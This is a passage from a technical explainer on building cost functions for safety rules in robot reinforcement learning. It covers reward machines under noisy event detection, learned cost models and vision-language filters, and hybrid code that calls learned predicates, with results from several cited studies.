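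If the logs show that recall is steady at 90 per cent, the designer only needs to set a smaller budget on measured cost. If recall drops from round to round, the detector needs to improve first, because a smaller budget would increase λ and could push the policy further into the detector's blind spots. The logged misses show which images to retrain the detector on, although rendered images may not include the glare, dirt and motion blur that cause misses on a real camera.

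## What happens when the rule depends on earlier events?

A program that checks a distance starts afresh at every step, so one bad frame does no lasting harm once the detector recovers. Some rules need a memory. Suppose a kitchen robot has to follow the rule "after touching raw meat, do not touch the plate until you have washed". Whether it may touch the plate depends on what it did earlier, so the program has to remember:

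```python
dirty = False

def cost(events):
    global dirty
    if "wash" in events: dirty = False
    if "touch_meat" in events: dirty = True
    return float(dirty and "touch_plate" in events)
```

`events` holds what the perception software detected in the current step. The table follows one sequence three times. In the first run, the software makes no mistakes. In the second, it misses the touch at step 1. In the third, it detects a wash at step 2 when the gripper only passes the tap.

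| Step | What the robot does | No errors | Missed touch | False wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touches the meat | dirty, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 | dirty, cost 0 |
| 2 | Passes the tap | dirty, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 |
| 3 | Touches the plate | dirty, cost 1 | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 |
| 4 | Touches the plate again | dirty, cost 1 | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 |
| 5 | Washes | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 |
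| 6 | Touches the plate | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 | clean, cost 0 |

A single error hides both violations, even though the software detects the plate correctly each time. The program's memory is correct again after the real wash at step 5. If the robot had handled ten more plates before washing, the program would have missed those violations too.

Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If the software failed to detect the wash at step 5, the program would assign a cost at step 6 and for every later plate until the software detected another wash.

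Small error rates also build up. Suppose the software falsely detects a wash in 1 per cent of steps, and the robot takes 50 steps to get from the meat to the plate. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one false detection clears the memory along the way is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The software would still score 99 per cent on a test that judged each step separately.

### The rule as a reward machine

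A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks events and assigns reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The machine has a small set of states, including a starting state and possibly terminal states that end the task. At each step, it receives the set of events that hold, moves to its next state and outputs a reward.

The events come from a labelling function, which takes the environment's state, the agent's action and the next state, and returns the events that hold for that step. Replacing the reward with a cost gives

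$$L_t = \mathcal{L}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, L_t), \qquad c_t = \delta_c(u_t, L_t),$$

where L is the set of events, u the machine's state, δ_u the rule for changing state and δ_c the cost. If at most one event happens per step, the kitchen rule needs only two states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Touches meat | Dirty | 0 |
| Clean | Touches plate | Clean | 0 |
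| Dirty | Washes | Clean | 0 |
| Dirty | Touches plate | Dirty | 1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and has zero cost. The Python program above implements the same machine, with `dirty` as its state, so a language model that wrote this code would have written a reward machine for costs.

The reward machine's state summarises the part of the past that matters to the rule, so a policy that receives it along with the environment's state doesn't need a record of everything the robot has done. But most work on reward machines assumes that the labelling function, which identifies events, is always right. That is easy to arrange when the function can read the simulator's memory. On a robot, the events have to come from detectors, which can be wrong, so the machine's state is uncertain.

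### Keeping a belief about the machine's state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations but cannot see the full state. The hidden part here is the machine's state. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible machine state, and use it to choose actions.

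*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, develops the idea further. It proves that the choice of detector doesn't change which policy is best, because the detector's output depends only on observations the policy already has. A better detector just makes the best policy easier to learn. This result relies on the agent receiving true rewards during training. If the detector also supplied the cost, changing the detector would change what the agent learns to avoid.

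Li and colleagues compare three ways to form the belief. The simplest, which they call Naive, makes a yes-or-no decision about each event and runs the machine as if those decisions were correct. If the detector gives a 30 per cent chance that the gripper touched the meat, Naive records no touch. It keeps no record of the uncertainty, and any mistake carries over to later steps, as in the table of kitchen events.

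Independent belief updating keeps the probabilities. At each step, it considers every state the machine might have been in and every set of events that might have happened, and adds up the probabilities that lead to each new state:

$$\tilde u_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,L} \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u',L)=u]\;\tilde u_{t-1}(u')\;P(L \mid h_t).$$

Here ũ is the belief, h is the history of observations and actions, and the bracket is 1 if events L take the machine from u′ to u and 0 otherwise. The formula treats the uncertainty at each step as independent of the uncertainty at earlier steps, which is often wrong.

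Suppose a dirty gripper is under a tap, but steam on the camera hides whether the water is running. The detector correctly gives a 30 per cent chance that the tap is on. The tap stays on or off throughout, so the chance that the gripper is still dirty is 70 per cent however long the robot waits. Independent updating multiplies by 0.7 for every frame, so its estimate falls to 49 per cent after two frames and about 3 per cent after ten, even though the robot has learned nothing new. If the robot then touched the plate, the program would calculate an expected cost of 0.03 instead of the correct 0.70.

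Independent updating also can't properly revise an earlier guess. Suppose it puts the chance that the gripper touched meat at 50 per cent, and a later image shows that the packet was sealed all along. The estimate should drop to zero. But in this machine only a wash leads from dirty to clean, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent unless the detector reports a wash. Li and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that the method can fail even with the best possible event probabilities.

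Their third method, temporal dependency modelling (TDM), predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to do this from recordings labelled with the true machine state. It can learn that ten steamy images of the same tap are no more informative than a single image, or that a sealed packet rules out an earlier touch.

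Those labels tie TDM to a particular rule. A detector for "touches meat" and "washes" could be used with many generated programs, whereas a network trained to predict "dirty" would need retraining if the rule changed. If the recordings included the true events, the designer could get the new labels by running the new machine on those events. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TDM may also do poorly when an important state change is rare in the recordings.

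### What the agents learned to do

The 2024 experiments used four simulated tasks:

- In Gold Mining, the agent had to dig up gold in a small grid and take it to a depot, but it couldn't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite.
- In Traffic Light, it had to drive through an intersection to fetch a package and return home. It received a delayed penalty for running a red light, and its only camera faced forwards.
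- In Kitchen, it had to make sure that three chores were done before leaving the house. Each had a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent couldn't check from outside the kitchen.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car had to touch the pillar whose colour matched an instruction, then enter a portal. The instruction named one of 18 colours.

Except in Gold Mining, the detectors were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per task. Li and colleagues averaged the results over eight training runs and compared the three methods with an agent that always knew the true events. They also trained an agent with a memory but no access to the machine's structure.

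| Task | Naive | Independent updating | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Usually dug up pyrite and left | Dug repeatedly in the same places | Dug in several places |
| Traffic Light | Reversed through the intersection, even on red | Waited for green | Waited for green |
| Kitchen | Did the chores | Stayed outside | Did the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |

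TDM learned about as quickly as the agent that had access to the true events, and it reached a similar final reward. The agent without the machine's structure made little progress on any task.

Traffic Light comes closest to a prohibition. A car reversing through the intersection can't see the light, and the light is red less than half the time, so Naive always predicted that no violation had occurred. The agent learned to reverse through because it was faster, even though the penalty in training came from the true events. Errors in its memory were therefore enough to make it unsafe. Li and colleagues also kept training the detector on the agent's own driving, but this couldn't solve the problem because the light was out of view.

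Independent updating avoided this mistake because it recorded some chance of a violation. In Kitchen, it failed in the same way as in the steamy tap example. It calculated the chance that each chore was done after t steps outside as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which reaches 98 per cent after ten steps, although the correct figure is still 33 per cent. The agent wandered around outside until the belief was high enough, and never went in to do the work.

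Naive succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. It rounded each one-in-three chance down to zero and treated all the chores as unfinished, which gave the agent a reason to go in and look. In Colour Matching, both simpler methods tracked the machine's state poorly during random driving, yet their agents learned the task. Li and colleagues think this is because the detectors were uncertain mainly when the car was near the distance that counted as touching a pillar, and a trained agent could drive closer. That works only for pillars the agent is supposed to touch, because it would have to stay farther away from forbidden ones.

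The group also used GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, without training it for the task. On 100 recorded episodes, it was nearly as useful for tracking the machine's state as the trained network. But GPT-4o received a clean drawing of the grid and only had to name the colour of the square the agent occupied, which is much easier than judging from a kitchen camera whether a gripper has touched raw meat.

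### Learning the machine from noisy events

A language model can write a machine when somebody has stated the rule. Otherwise, the agent has to work out the machine from experience, and noisy events make that harder. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, developed a method called Prob-IRM for this. It works roughly as follows:

1. A sensor reports whether each event has occurred, and Bayes' rule turns the report into a probability.
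2. The agent acts and records these probabilities, along with whether the episode reached the goal, hit a dead end or remained incomplete. Prob-IRM assumes that this outcome is known for certain.
3. The software draws several possible sequences of definite events from each record. An event with a probability of 0.8 appears in about 80 per cent of them.
4. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for a machine that is simple and explains most of the sequences. It can leave unlikely sequences unexplained if accounting for them would make the machine too complicated.
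5. The agent trains with this machine, using independent belief updating. If the machine's predictions of the outcomes become too inaccurate, ILASP looks for a new one and the policy starts again from scratch.

The first step matters because even a good sensor can be unreliable for rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example in their extended paper, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. A sensor for coffee machines is right 99 per cent of the time, both when a machine is present and when it isn't. Coffee machines occupy only 2 of the 108 squares in an office. When the sensor detects one, the chance that it is there is about 65 per cent, because the many squares without a machine produce about half as many false detections as there are real ones. Washing is also rare in a robot's day, so a detected wash might be much less reliable than the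 sensor's accuracy suggests.

The 2024 experiments used tasks in this simulated office, such as collecting coffee and then delivering it while avoiding decorations. To vary the noise, Parać and colleagues set the probability that a detected event was real to 100, 90, 80 or 50 per cent. When only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy, Prob-IRM often matched agents that had a correct, handwritten machine. It did worse than those agents on the coffee-and-mail task at 50 per cent and on a task with four locations at 80 and 50 per cent.

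With noise in all the sensors for the coffee task, the practical limit was a noise setting of about 75 per cent. At 50 per cent, the experiment didn't finish within 24 hours. Yes-or-no decisions either worked or failed completely, depending on the cut-off. At a noise setting of 80 per cent, the agent learned the task with a cut-off of 0.7, which accepted the detections, but learned nothing with a cut-off of 0.9, which rejected them all.

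The 2026 version replaced the table of action values with a neural network trained by PPO. Parac and colleagues also added WaterWorld, a simulation in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared Prob-IRM with a recurrent network without a machine and with ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine but assumes the events are correct. The table gives results at 100, 90 and 80 per cent, again with noise only in the sensors for the first events.

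| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent network | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every level | Not reliably solved | Did well only without noise |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at every level | Not solved | Did well only without noise |
| Four locations in order | Solved at 100 and 90, worse at 80 | Not solved | Did well only without noise |
| Three colours in order | Solved at every level | Learned much more slowly | Did well only without noise |
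| Three colours, partly in order | Solved at every level | Solved, but more slowly | Did well only without noise |
| Four colours in order | Solved at every level | No progress | Failed even without noise |

Agents with handwritten machines generally did about as well as Prob-IRM and often learned faster, since they didn't have to find the machine first. ISA failed on the last task because its search ran out of time, so that failure is little evidence about the effect of noise.

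With the sensors at 80 per cent, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five. If each of five events independently had an 80 per cent chance of being read correctly, all five would be correct only about a third of the time, which would leave ILASP with few clean examples.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the machine learned by Prob-IRM did better than the correct one. Each step carried a small chance of a false coffee detection and a false office detection, and these chances accumulated until the correct machine wrongly marked the task as finished. The learned machine did this more slowly. A correctly written rule can work worse than an altered one when the events are noisy. For a prohibition, though, somebody would have to check that the altered machine still forbade the right things.

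Prob-IRM also wrongly treats repeated readings as independent evidence. In the coffee example, an agent that stays on the same square and keeps getting the same reading raises its belief that it has coffee from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but Li and colleagues' agents exploited the same error in Gold Mining and Kitchen. How much the error matters probably depends on whether the agent gains more by repeating an uncertain observation than by finishing the task properly.

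### Using the belief to calculate a cost

All these experiments concern reward and task success, and none gave the agent a separate cost or a budget. Li and colleagues describe how the Naive agent ran red lights but don't report how many violations each method missed. Every test in these experiments took place in simulation.

Prob-IRM uses the belief to average the reward over the machine's possible states, and a cost could be averaged in the same way. If the robot knows that it has touched the plate, the expected cost is the probability that the gripper was dirty. At 30 per cent per touch, ten touches would add 3 to the measured cost, whereas Naive would add nothing. Even though the robot would be unsure about each touch, the measured total would equal the true total on average if the probabilities were accurate for the situations the policy visits.

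Prob-IRM would need changes to do this. Its machines give reward when they change state, and a failure leads to a state that ends the task. In the kitchen machine, a violation leaves the gripper dirty and the robot carries on, so the cost has to depend on the event as well as the state. Prob-IRM also requires the outcome of each episode. For it to learn a prohibition, somebody would have to know which episodes broke the rule, and a hygiene violation may have no visible sign at the time.

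The office tasks do include one simple prohibition. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure. In one test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensor noise with trained classifiers. The decoration classifier was the least accurate of the eight, with an average F1 score of 0.59, where 1 means no misses or false detections. Agents with learned and handwritten machines both did worse than they should have. But avoiding a decoration requires no memory, so this test doesn't show how well an agent would follow the kitchen rule.

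If the expected cost had a budget, a robot that was unsure whether its gripper was dirty would have a good reason to wash it again, and a wash that was easy to detect would remove the uncertainty. But with independent updating, the robot could lower the measured cost just as well by holding its gripper under a dry tap.

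## Can a learned cost replace the program altogether?

The kitchen rule depends on only three events, each easy to name, but other rules are harder to break down. "Don't leave the pan where it could tip over" depends on the pan's weight, its handle and how much of it hangs over the counter, and a programmer would probably miss some cases. One alternative is to drop the code and have a model compute the cost directly from what the robot senses. The model could compare the rule with a written description of the scene, learn from labeled images, or judge new images using its general knowledge.

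### Comparing the rule with a description

Lou and colleagues published a text-based method in 2024. It predicts the cost in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule, so that a long warning about molten rock becomes something like "avoid lava".
2. A smaller language model converts the shortened rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A program called a descriptor fills in a template to describe the agent's current observation and action, and the smaller model converts this description into an embedding too.
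4. The cost is 1 if the two embeddings are similar enough, and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, the predicted cost is 1 when

$$\frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\lVert h_c\rVert\,\lVert h_o\rVert} > T,$$

where h_c is the embedding of the rule, h_o the embedding of the description and T a threshold. Lou and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of rules, so that two rules would have similar embeddings only if they prohibited the same thing. The agent never received the true cost in training.

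Lou and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated navigation task, with 20 rules for each. In a grid world, the agent collected objects while avoiding lava, water or grass, depending on the episode's rule. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding one of four types of hazard. Agents trained on the predicted cost learned to follow the rules, as did agents trained on the true cost. On some tasks, the agents trained on the predicted cost had fewer violations, and the researchers suggest that false alarms made them more cautious.

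The accuracy figures fit that explanation. On one grid layout, the fine-tuned model caught 98.0 per cent of violations, and 89.8 per cent of the steps it flagged were real violations. If those rates held throughout training, a measured cost of 25 would correspond to about 23 real violations. Without fine-tuning, the model caught 86.6 per cent of violations, but a measured cost of 25 would still correspond to about 25 real violations, because the misses and false alarms would almost cancel out.

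The method depended on both language models. On a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode with the full method and 6.8 times when GPT-3.5 no longer shortened the rules. When Lou and colleagues replaced the smaller model with a simpler network, training on the predicted cost collapsed, although the same network worked well when the agent received the true cost. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the description broke the rule worked less well than using the embeddings, but both are old models now.

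This method depends heavily on the descriptor. A template can mention lava only if other software has already identified it, which is easy in a grid world because the simulator stores the type of every square. On a robot, a captioning model would have to write the description from a camera image, and it could leave out a detail the rule depends on. Lou and colleagues mention captioning as an option but tested only templates.

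Distances would be a problem even with a perfect caption. "The robot is 0.25 m from the hazard" and "the robot is 0.35 m from the hazard" would probably have almost the same embedding, so no value of T could reliably separate them. A template could solve this by calling the robot "too close" when it is less than 0.3 m from the hazard, but then the template would contain the cost program.

### Training a network on labelled images

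A network can learn to evaluate camera images from labeled examples, and in a simulator the labels can come from the objects' exact positions. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained safety filters for a simulated robot arm this way in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. A latent safety filter works on a compressed representation of the camera images instead of a list of object positions. Theirs also takes the text of the rule as input, so one filter can enforce several rules.

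The labels come from a failure function, which is negative when the arm breaks the rule. For a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", it is

$$h(s,c) = d_{\min}(s,c) - d_{\text{thresh}},$$

where s is the exact state and c the rule. The distance d_min is the shortest one between any forbidden object and any part of the arm or whatever it is holding. The threshold is 2 cm.

The filter has to act before h becomes negative, so it needs a prediction. Tabbara and colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It assigns each state the value

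$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t),$$

which is the lowest h that will occur if the arm acts as safely as it can from now on. An arm 10 cm from the bottle has an h of 0.08, but if it were moving too fast to stop, V would be negative. Because V depends on the worst moment and doesn't add up costs, there is no budget, and a single contact counts as failure.

A critic learns to estimate this value for each possible action. It runs on the robot, unlike the privileged critics that a designer discards after training. If its estimate for the planned action is too low, the filter samples other actions and, among those with estimates high enough to count as safe, chooses the one closest to the planned action.

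To measure the effect of perception, Tabbara and colleagues trained two versions on the same labels. The first received the exact positions of the objects and a code for the current rule. The second received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, the gripper's position and orientation, and the text of the rule. The second version processed these inputs with part of π0.5, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

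The tasks were to move a block past obstacles, wipe a table without touching certain objects, and stack coloured blocks in a given order. The controller that proposed the actions ignored the rules. Each figure in the table comes from 50 simulated scenes.

| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: scenes with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
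| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: scenes with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: share of dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Four blocks: grasped in the right order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

In the block-moving task, the camera version had the same collision rate as the simulator-state version, but it intervened on about 18 per cent of steps instead of 9 and completed fewer tasks. Equal collision rates over 50 scenes also don't establish that the two are equally safe. The loss from using cameras is clearer in the wiping task and in stacking four blocks.

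Even when the filter had exact positions, the arm still hit a forbidden object in nearly half the scenes of both avoidance tasks. Much of the problem therefore lies outside perception. For example, when two forbidden objects were close together, the filter often steered the arm away from one and into the other.

Tabbara and colleagues say missing depth is a major cause of the camera version's failures. If the arm and a bottle overlap in the external camera's image, the arm may be touching the bottle or passing in front of it. The compression averages 968 sets of numbers into one, which could also lose information about location.

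They then tested whether the camera version responded to the rule or avoided everything. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26 per cent of trials and touched an allowed object in 74 per cent. With objects the filter hadn't been trained on, those figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so it barely distinguished forbidden objects from allowed ones. A cost program can switch from a wine bottle to a coffee pot if the object's name is changed in the code, although its detector would still have to find the pot.

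The filter was also too slow for a real arm. Each intervention took about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the 50 available at 20 steps a second, and the simulator paused until it finished. Using the trained policy's safe action without sampling alternatives would take about 43 milliseconds. With this shortcut, the camera version had similar collision rates, at 44 per cent for moving a block and 66 per cent for wiping, but the arm grasped four blocks in the right order only 36 per cent of the time.

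### Getting the labels from a generated program

Tabbara and colleagues assume that a user provides the failure function. A language model could write it instead, although they didn't test this. The five-line program needs only a small change:

```python
def h(sim, name="hazard0", limit=0.3):
    robot = sim.data.get_body_xpos("robot")[:2]
    hazard = sim.data.get_body_xpos(name)[:2]
    return np.linalg.norm(robot - hazard) - limit
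```

This returns a negative number wherever the original returned 1. A designer could use it to train a network as follows:

1. Run a simulated robot and save what its cameras and joint sensors would record at each step.
2. Run the generated program on the exact state at the same step, and save the result as the label.
3. Train a network to predict the label from the sensor data and the text of the rule.
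4. Put the network on the robot and leave the program in the simulator.

The recordings need to include many violations, which a careful robot rarely commits. Tabbara and colleagues built a dataset that would suit this purpose well. Of its 5,000 simulated recordings, 88.6 per cent contain at least one violation. Each recording includes views from six cameras and the position of every object in every frame. Because the positions are saved, a new program could relabel the same images for a new rule without rerunning the simulator.

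A network trained on the program's labels would learn the program's mistakes. If the code measured distance to the centre of a shelf instead of its edge, the network would learn to do the same, and more training data would make it reproduce the mistake more accurately. A person should therefore review the program before it labels anything.

Some labels would also depend on facts that the images don't show. Suppose the arm hides a bottle from the camera, and the distance is zero in half of these cases and 20 cm in the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, 10 cm, and a filter with a 2 cm threshold would let the arm continue. If the labels were 0 and 1, the network could learn to predict a 50 per cent chance of a violation, and the designer could set the filter to stop the arm at 10 per cent or more. To provide the same caution, a network that predicts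 distance would need to estimate a low percentile instead of the average.

Networks trained on rendered images may also do worse with real cameras, and Tabbara and colleagues ran no tests on a physical robot. Testing the network on a few hundred real images with measured distances would at least show how much accuracy it loses.

### Scoring images with a general model

A general vision-language model needs no labelled images from the task. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested such a model as an additional safety signal. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP to compare each image with four descriptions of safe driving and four of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

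The agent still received the simulator's exact cost, so the experiment doesn't test a replacement for the cost program. CLIP's safe-driving score added a small bonus to the reward, weighted by the gap between the safe and dangerous scores. The update of the multiplier λ also included CLIP's average danger score.

The main measure was the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded 100, four times the budget of 25. The results come from the MetaDrive driving simulator and a task in which a small car has to reach a goal. The comparison method was PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

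| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophe rate without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Car reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The drop in catastrophe rate on Hard looks useful, but Tetteh and Fleming treat its size as imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 22 percentage points. When they retrained the same configuration, the rate on the four seeds shared by both sets differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the apparent benefit.

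Some of the agents on Hard may have driven less. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. Leaving those episodes out gives catastrophe rates of about 27 per cent with CLIP and 33 per cent without it, which halves the difference. This is only a rough check, because it removes episodes partly on the basis of their results.

CLIP's danger score had almost no effect on λ. Its weight was so small that it changed the effective budget by about 0.001, while the cost typically differed from the budget by 15. A larger weight wouldn't have provided a warning either, because the update uses an average over 20,000 steps, which would remove the timing from even a perfect collision detector's output.

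Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether the individual scores predicted collisions in the racing task FormulaOne-L2. They looked at the 40 steps before a collision (up to 1.6 seconds) and calculated the AUC for each score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen step shortly before a collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen step that no collision follows, so 0.5 is chance. All 96 AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497. The number of steps since the start of the episode was a better predictor, with AUCs of 0.512 to 0.614.

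An AUC far below 0.5 can still be informative, since a designer could reverse the score. But part of the pattern came from differences between episodes, and a danger score that falls before a crash doesn't measure what its description suggests. The score also hardly varied, averaging 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065. It never fell below 0.59, so a cost program with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged every step.

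The result applies to a race in which no agent completed even the first of seven stages. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure advance warning on MetaDrive. They used one of the smaller versions of CLIP, which dates from 2021.

Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 newer vision-language models on the more basic question of whether a picture shows that the rule has already been broken. Each model received the rule and two camera views of a simulated arm. Half of the 500 pictures showed failures, such as a bottle that the arm was touching or had knocked over.

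| Model | Failures detected | Safe pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Even the most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER, missed 44 per cent of failures. It also raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent of safe pictures, above a limit of 25 false alarms per 1,000 safe steps.

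Giving the models ten consecutive frames didn't solve the problem. Gemini Robotics-ER detected only 37.6 per cent of the sequences that contained a failure. It correctly identified the object closest to the gripper 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 52 per cent of the time. A model that often gets this wrong cannot reliably judge a rule about distance. Because of these results, Tabbara and colleagues used simulator distances to train their filters.

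They suggest that such models could still label training images. Random mistakes would partly average out over many examples, but a network trained on the labels would learn any consistent mistakes, such as missing every contact that the arm hides from the camera.

### Giving up the readable rule

A learned cost would be most useful for rules that are hard to describe geometrically. Tabbara and colleagues give examples such as rules against spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. However, their trained filters used only distances, and the vision-language models were unreliable even at detecting contact and toppled objects. So the experiments don't yet show that a learned cost can enforce such rules.

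A distance rule is much harder to adjust with a learned cost than with a cost program. Suppose a warehouse decides that its robots must stay 0.5 m from paint instead of 0.3 m. In a cost program, somebody changes one number. With a learned filter, somebody has to relabel the images and retrain, which took Tabbara and colleagues three to five days per filter on one high-end GPU. In Lou and colleagues' method, T is a similarity between texts, so no setting of T corresponds to an extra 20 cm.

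If a network predicted the distance in metres, the designer could still adjust the limit by changing the number subtracted from its output. But the network would then be a distance sensor, and the subtraction and comparison with zero would still be a cost program.

Mistakes are also harder to trace with a learned filter. With a program, a designer can test the rule and the perception separately. If a learned filter stops the robot beside a bucket, it may have mistaken the bucket for a paint tin, which is a perception error, or learned to avoid all round containers, which is a wrong rule. The filter's output is the same in both cases.

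Each method allows a different check. Lou and colleagues' descriptions are readable, so a person can compare "the robot is touching the paint" with the scene before looking at the similarity score. A vision-language model can generate an explanation of its answer, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the answer came from the right evidence. With a network trained on a program's labels, the designer can check the program against the written rule in the simulator, then check the network against the program. This separates mistakes in the rule from mistakes in the network, but on the robot only the network's output is available.

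Few rules involve only distance or only appearance. "Stay 0.3 m from any open tin" contains a number that people may want to change and a condition that is easier to learn from images. A program could keep the number and call a learned predicate to decide whether the tin is open.

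## How can code be combined with learned predicates?

A hybrid cost program handles distances, thresholds, counting and logic in ordinary code. It calls a learned predicate for questions that can't be answered from object positions, such as "is the pan hot?"

For the rule "do not bring a knife within 1 m of a person", the program could be:

```python
def cost(robot, camera):
    if robot.gripper_is_open():                           # joint sensor
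        return 0.0
    view = camera.crop(robot.gripper)
    if not ask(view, "Is the robot holding a knife?"):    # LEARNED: vision-language model
        return 0.0
    people = detect(camera, "person")                     # LEARNED: detector
    gaps = [np.linalg.norm(p.points - robot.gripper_xyz, axis=1).min()
            for p in people]
    return float(min(gaps, default=np.inf) < 1.0)
```

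The function `ask` sends a cropped image and a question to a vision-language model. `detect` returns a cloud of 3D points for each person it finds, so the program can measure the distance to an outstretched hand instead of the middle of the body. The rest of the code needs no learned model.

A reviewer can find some mistakes by reading the code. This version measures from the gripper, so a 20 cm blade pointing forwards could come within 0.8 m of someone without a penalty. It also does not cover a knife on a tray.

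A vision-language model may be too slow to call at every step. Since the robot can only pick up a knife by closing its gripper, the program could instead ask the model once per grasp whether the object is a knife, store the answer and check only the distance at every step. A wrong answer would then last until the robot put the object down, much as one missed touch of raw meat hid every later violation of the kitchen rule.

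### How models write the predicates

Researchers have mostly built such predicates for planning. Planning requires knowing which statements are true now, which must be true before each action, and which each action will change. Three systems generate the predicates in different ways.

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write predicates as Python functions that can themselves query a vision-language model. The function for "the robot is holding the block" first checks the gripper, as the knife program does, and returns false if the fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the block and the robot, then queries the model. The sensor check rules out some false detections and avoids a slow query.

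The query gives the model the current image, with each object numbered. An arm often hides what it is holding, so the query also includes the previous image, the last action and the predicate's previous value. If the last action was to pick up a jug, the jug is more likely to be in the gripper than beside it. This context should help on average, but it could carry an earlier mistake forward.

Other predicates in VisualPredicator use no image. One checks whether a block is on a plate, either directly or on top of other blocks, by combining the results of simpler predicates. The robot tries plans in simulation, and the software keeps the predicates that best predict which actions will succeed, favoring small sets.

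In *InterPreT*, the predicates come from conversation. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *InterPreT*, used GPT-4 in three roles:

1. A person watches the robot and explains its mistakes, for example that it can't pick up a coaster because the coaster is too large to grasp. The first role extracts a new predicate, "the object is small enough to grasp", and records that it is false for the coaster.
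2. The second role writes a Python function for the predicate. The function can call a perception interface, which supplies facts such as the category and bounding box of each detected object.
3. The third role runs the function on the current scene and rewrites it if the result disagrees with what the person said.

On the hardest test, with new and more complex tasks, the robot succeeded 73 per cent of the time in simulation and 40 per cent on real hardware. These figures measure completed tasks, so the failures include those caused by bad grasps and bad plans as well as wrong predicates. The correction step can miss errors in a safety rule because it depends on a person noticing them. People notice when a robot stops for no reason, but they may not notice that it passed them at 0.9 m with a knife.

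In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) learned predicates from fewer than 15 human demonstrations. A vision-language model takes images from before and after each action and generates candidate predicates, such as "there are no objects on the table". The same kind of model then labels each candidate true or false in each image. A search selects a small set of predicates that makes planning efficient. Using these predicates, a four-legged Spot robot with an arm completed two long tasks in rooms that differed from those in the demonstrations.

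That selection step wouldn't suit a prohibition, such as a rule against carrying a knife towards a person. The demonstrations contain only successful actions, so nobody in them does this, and a predicate about knives near people wouldn't improve the plans. A cost program should therefore take its predicates from the rule itself.

These three systems don't generate cost code from the text of a rule, and neither do the other systems discussed below, which either plan or enforce handwritten rules. Code-as-Monitor comes closer because it turns natural-language constraints into functions, but those functions only do arithmetic on tracked points.

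### How reliable are the answers?

In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested how well vision-language models supply predicates to a planner. Their software turns each predicate into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model's answers give the planner its starting state. Before each action, the model checks that the action's conditions hold, and afterwards it checks that the action had the expected effects. If a check fails, the model assesses the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan.

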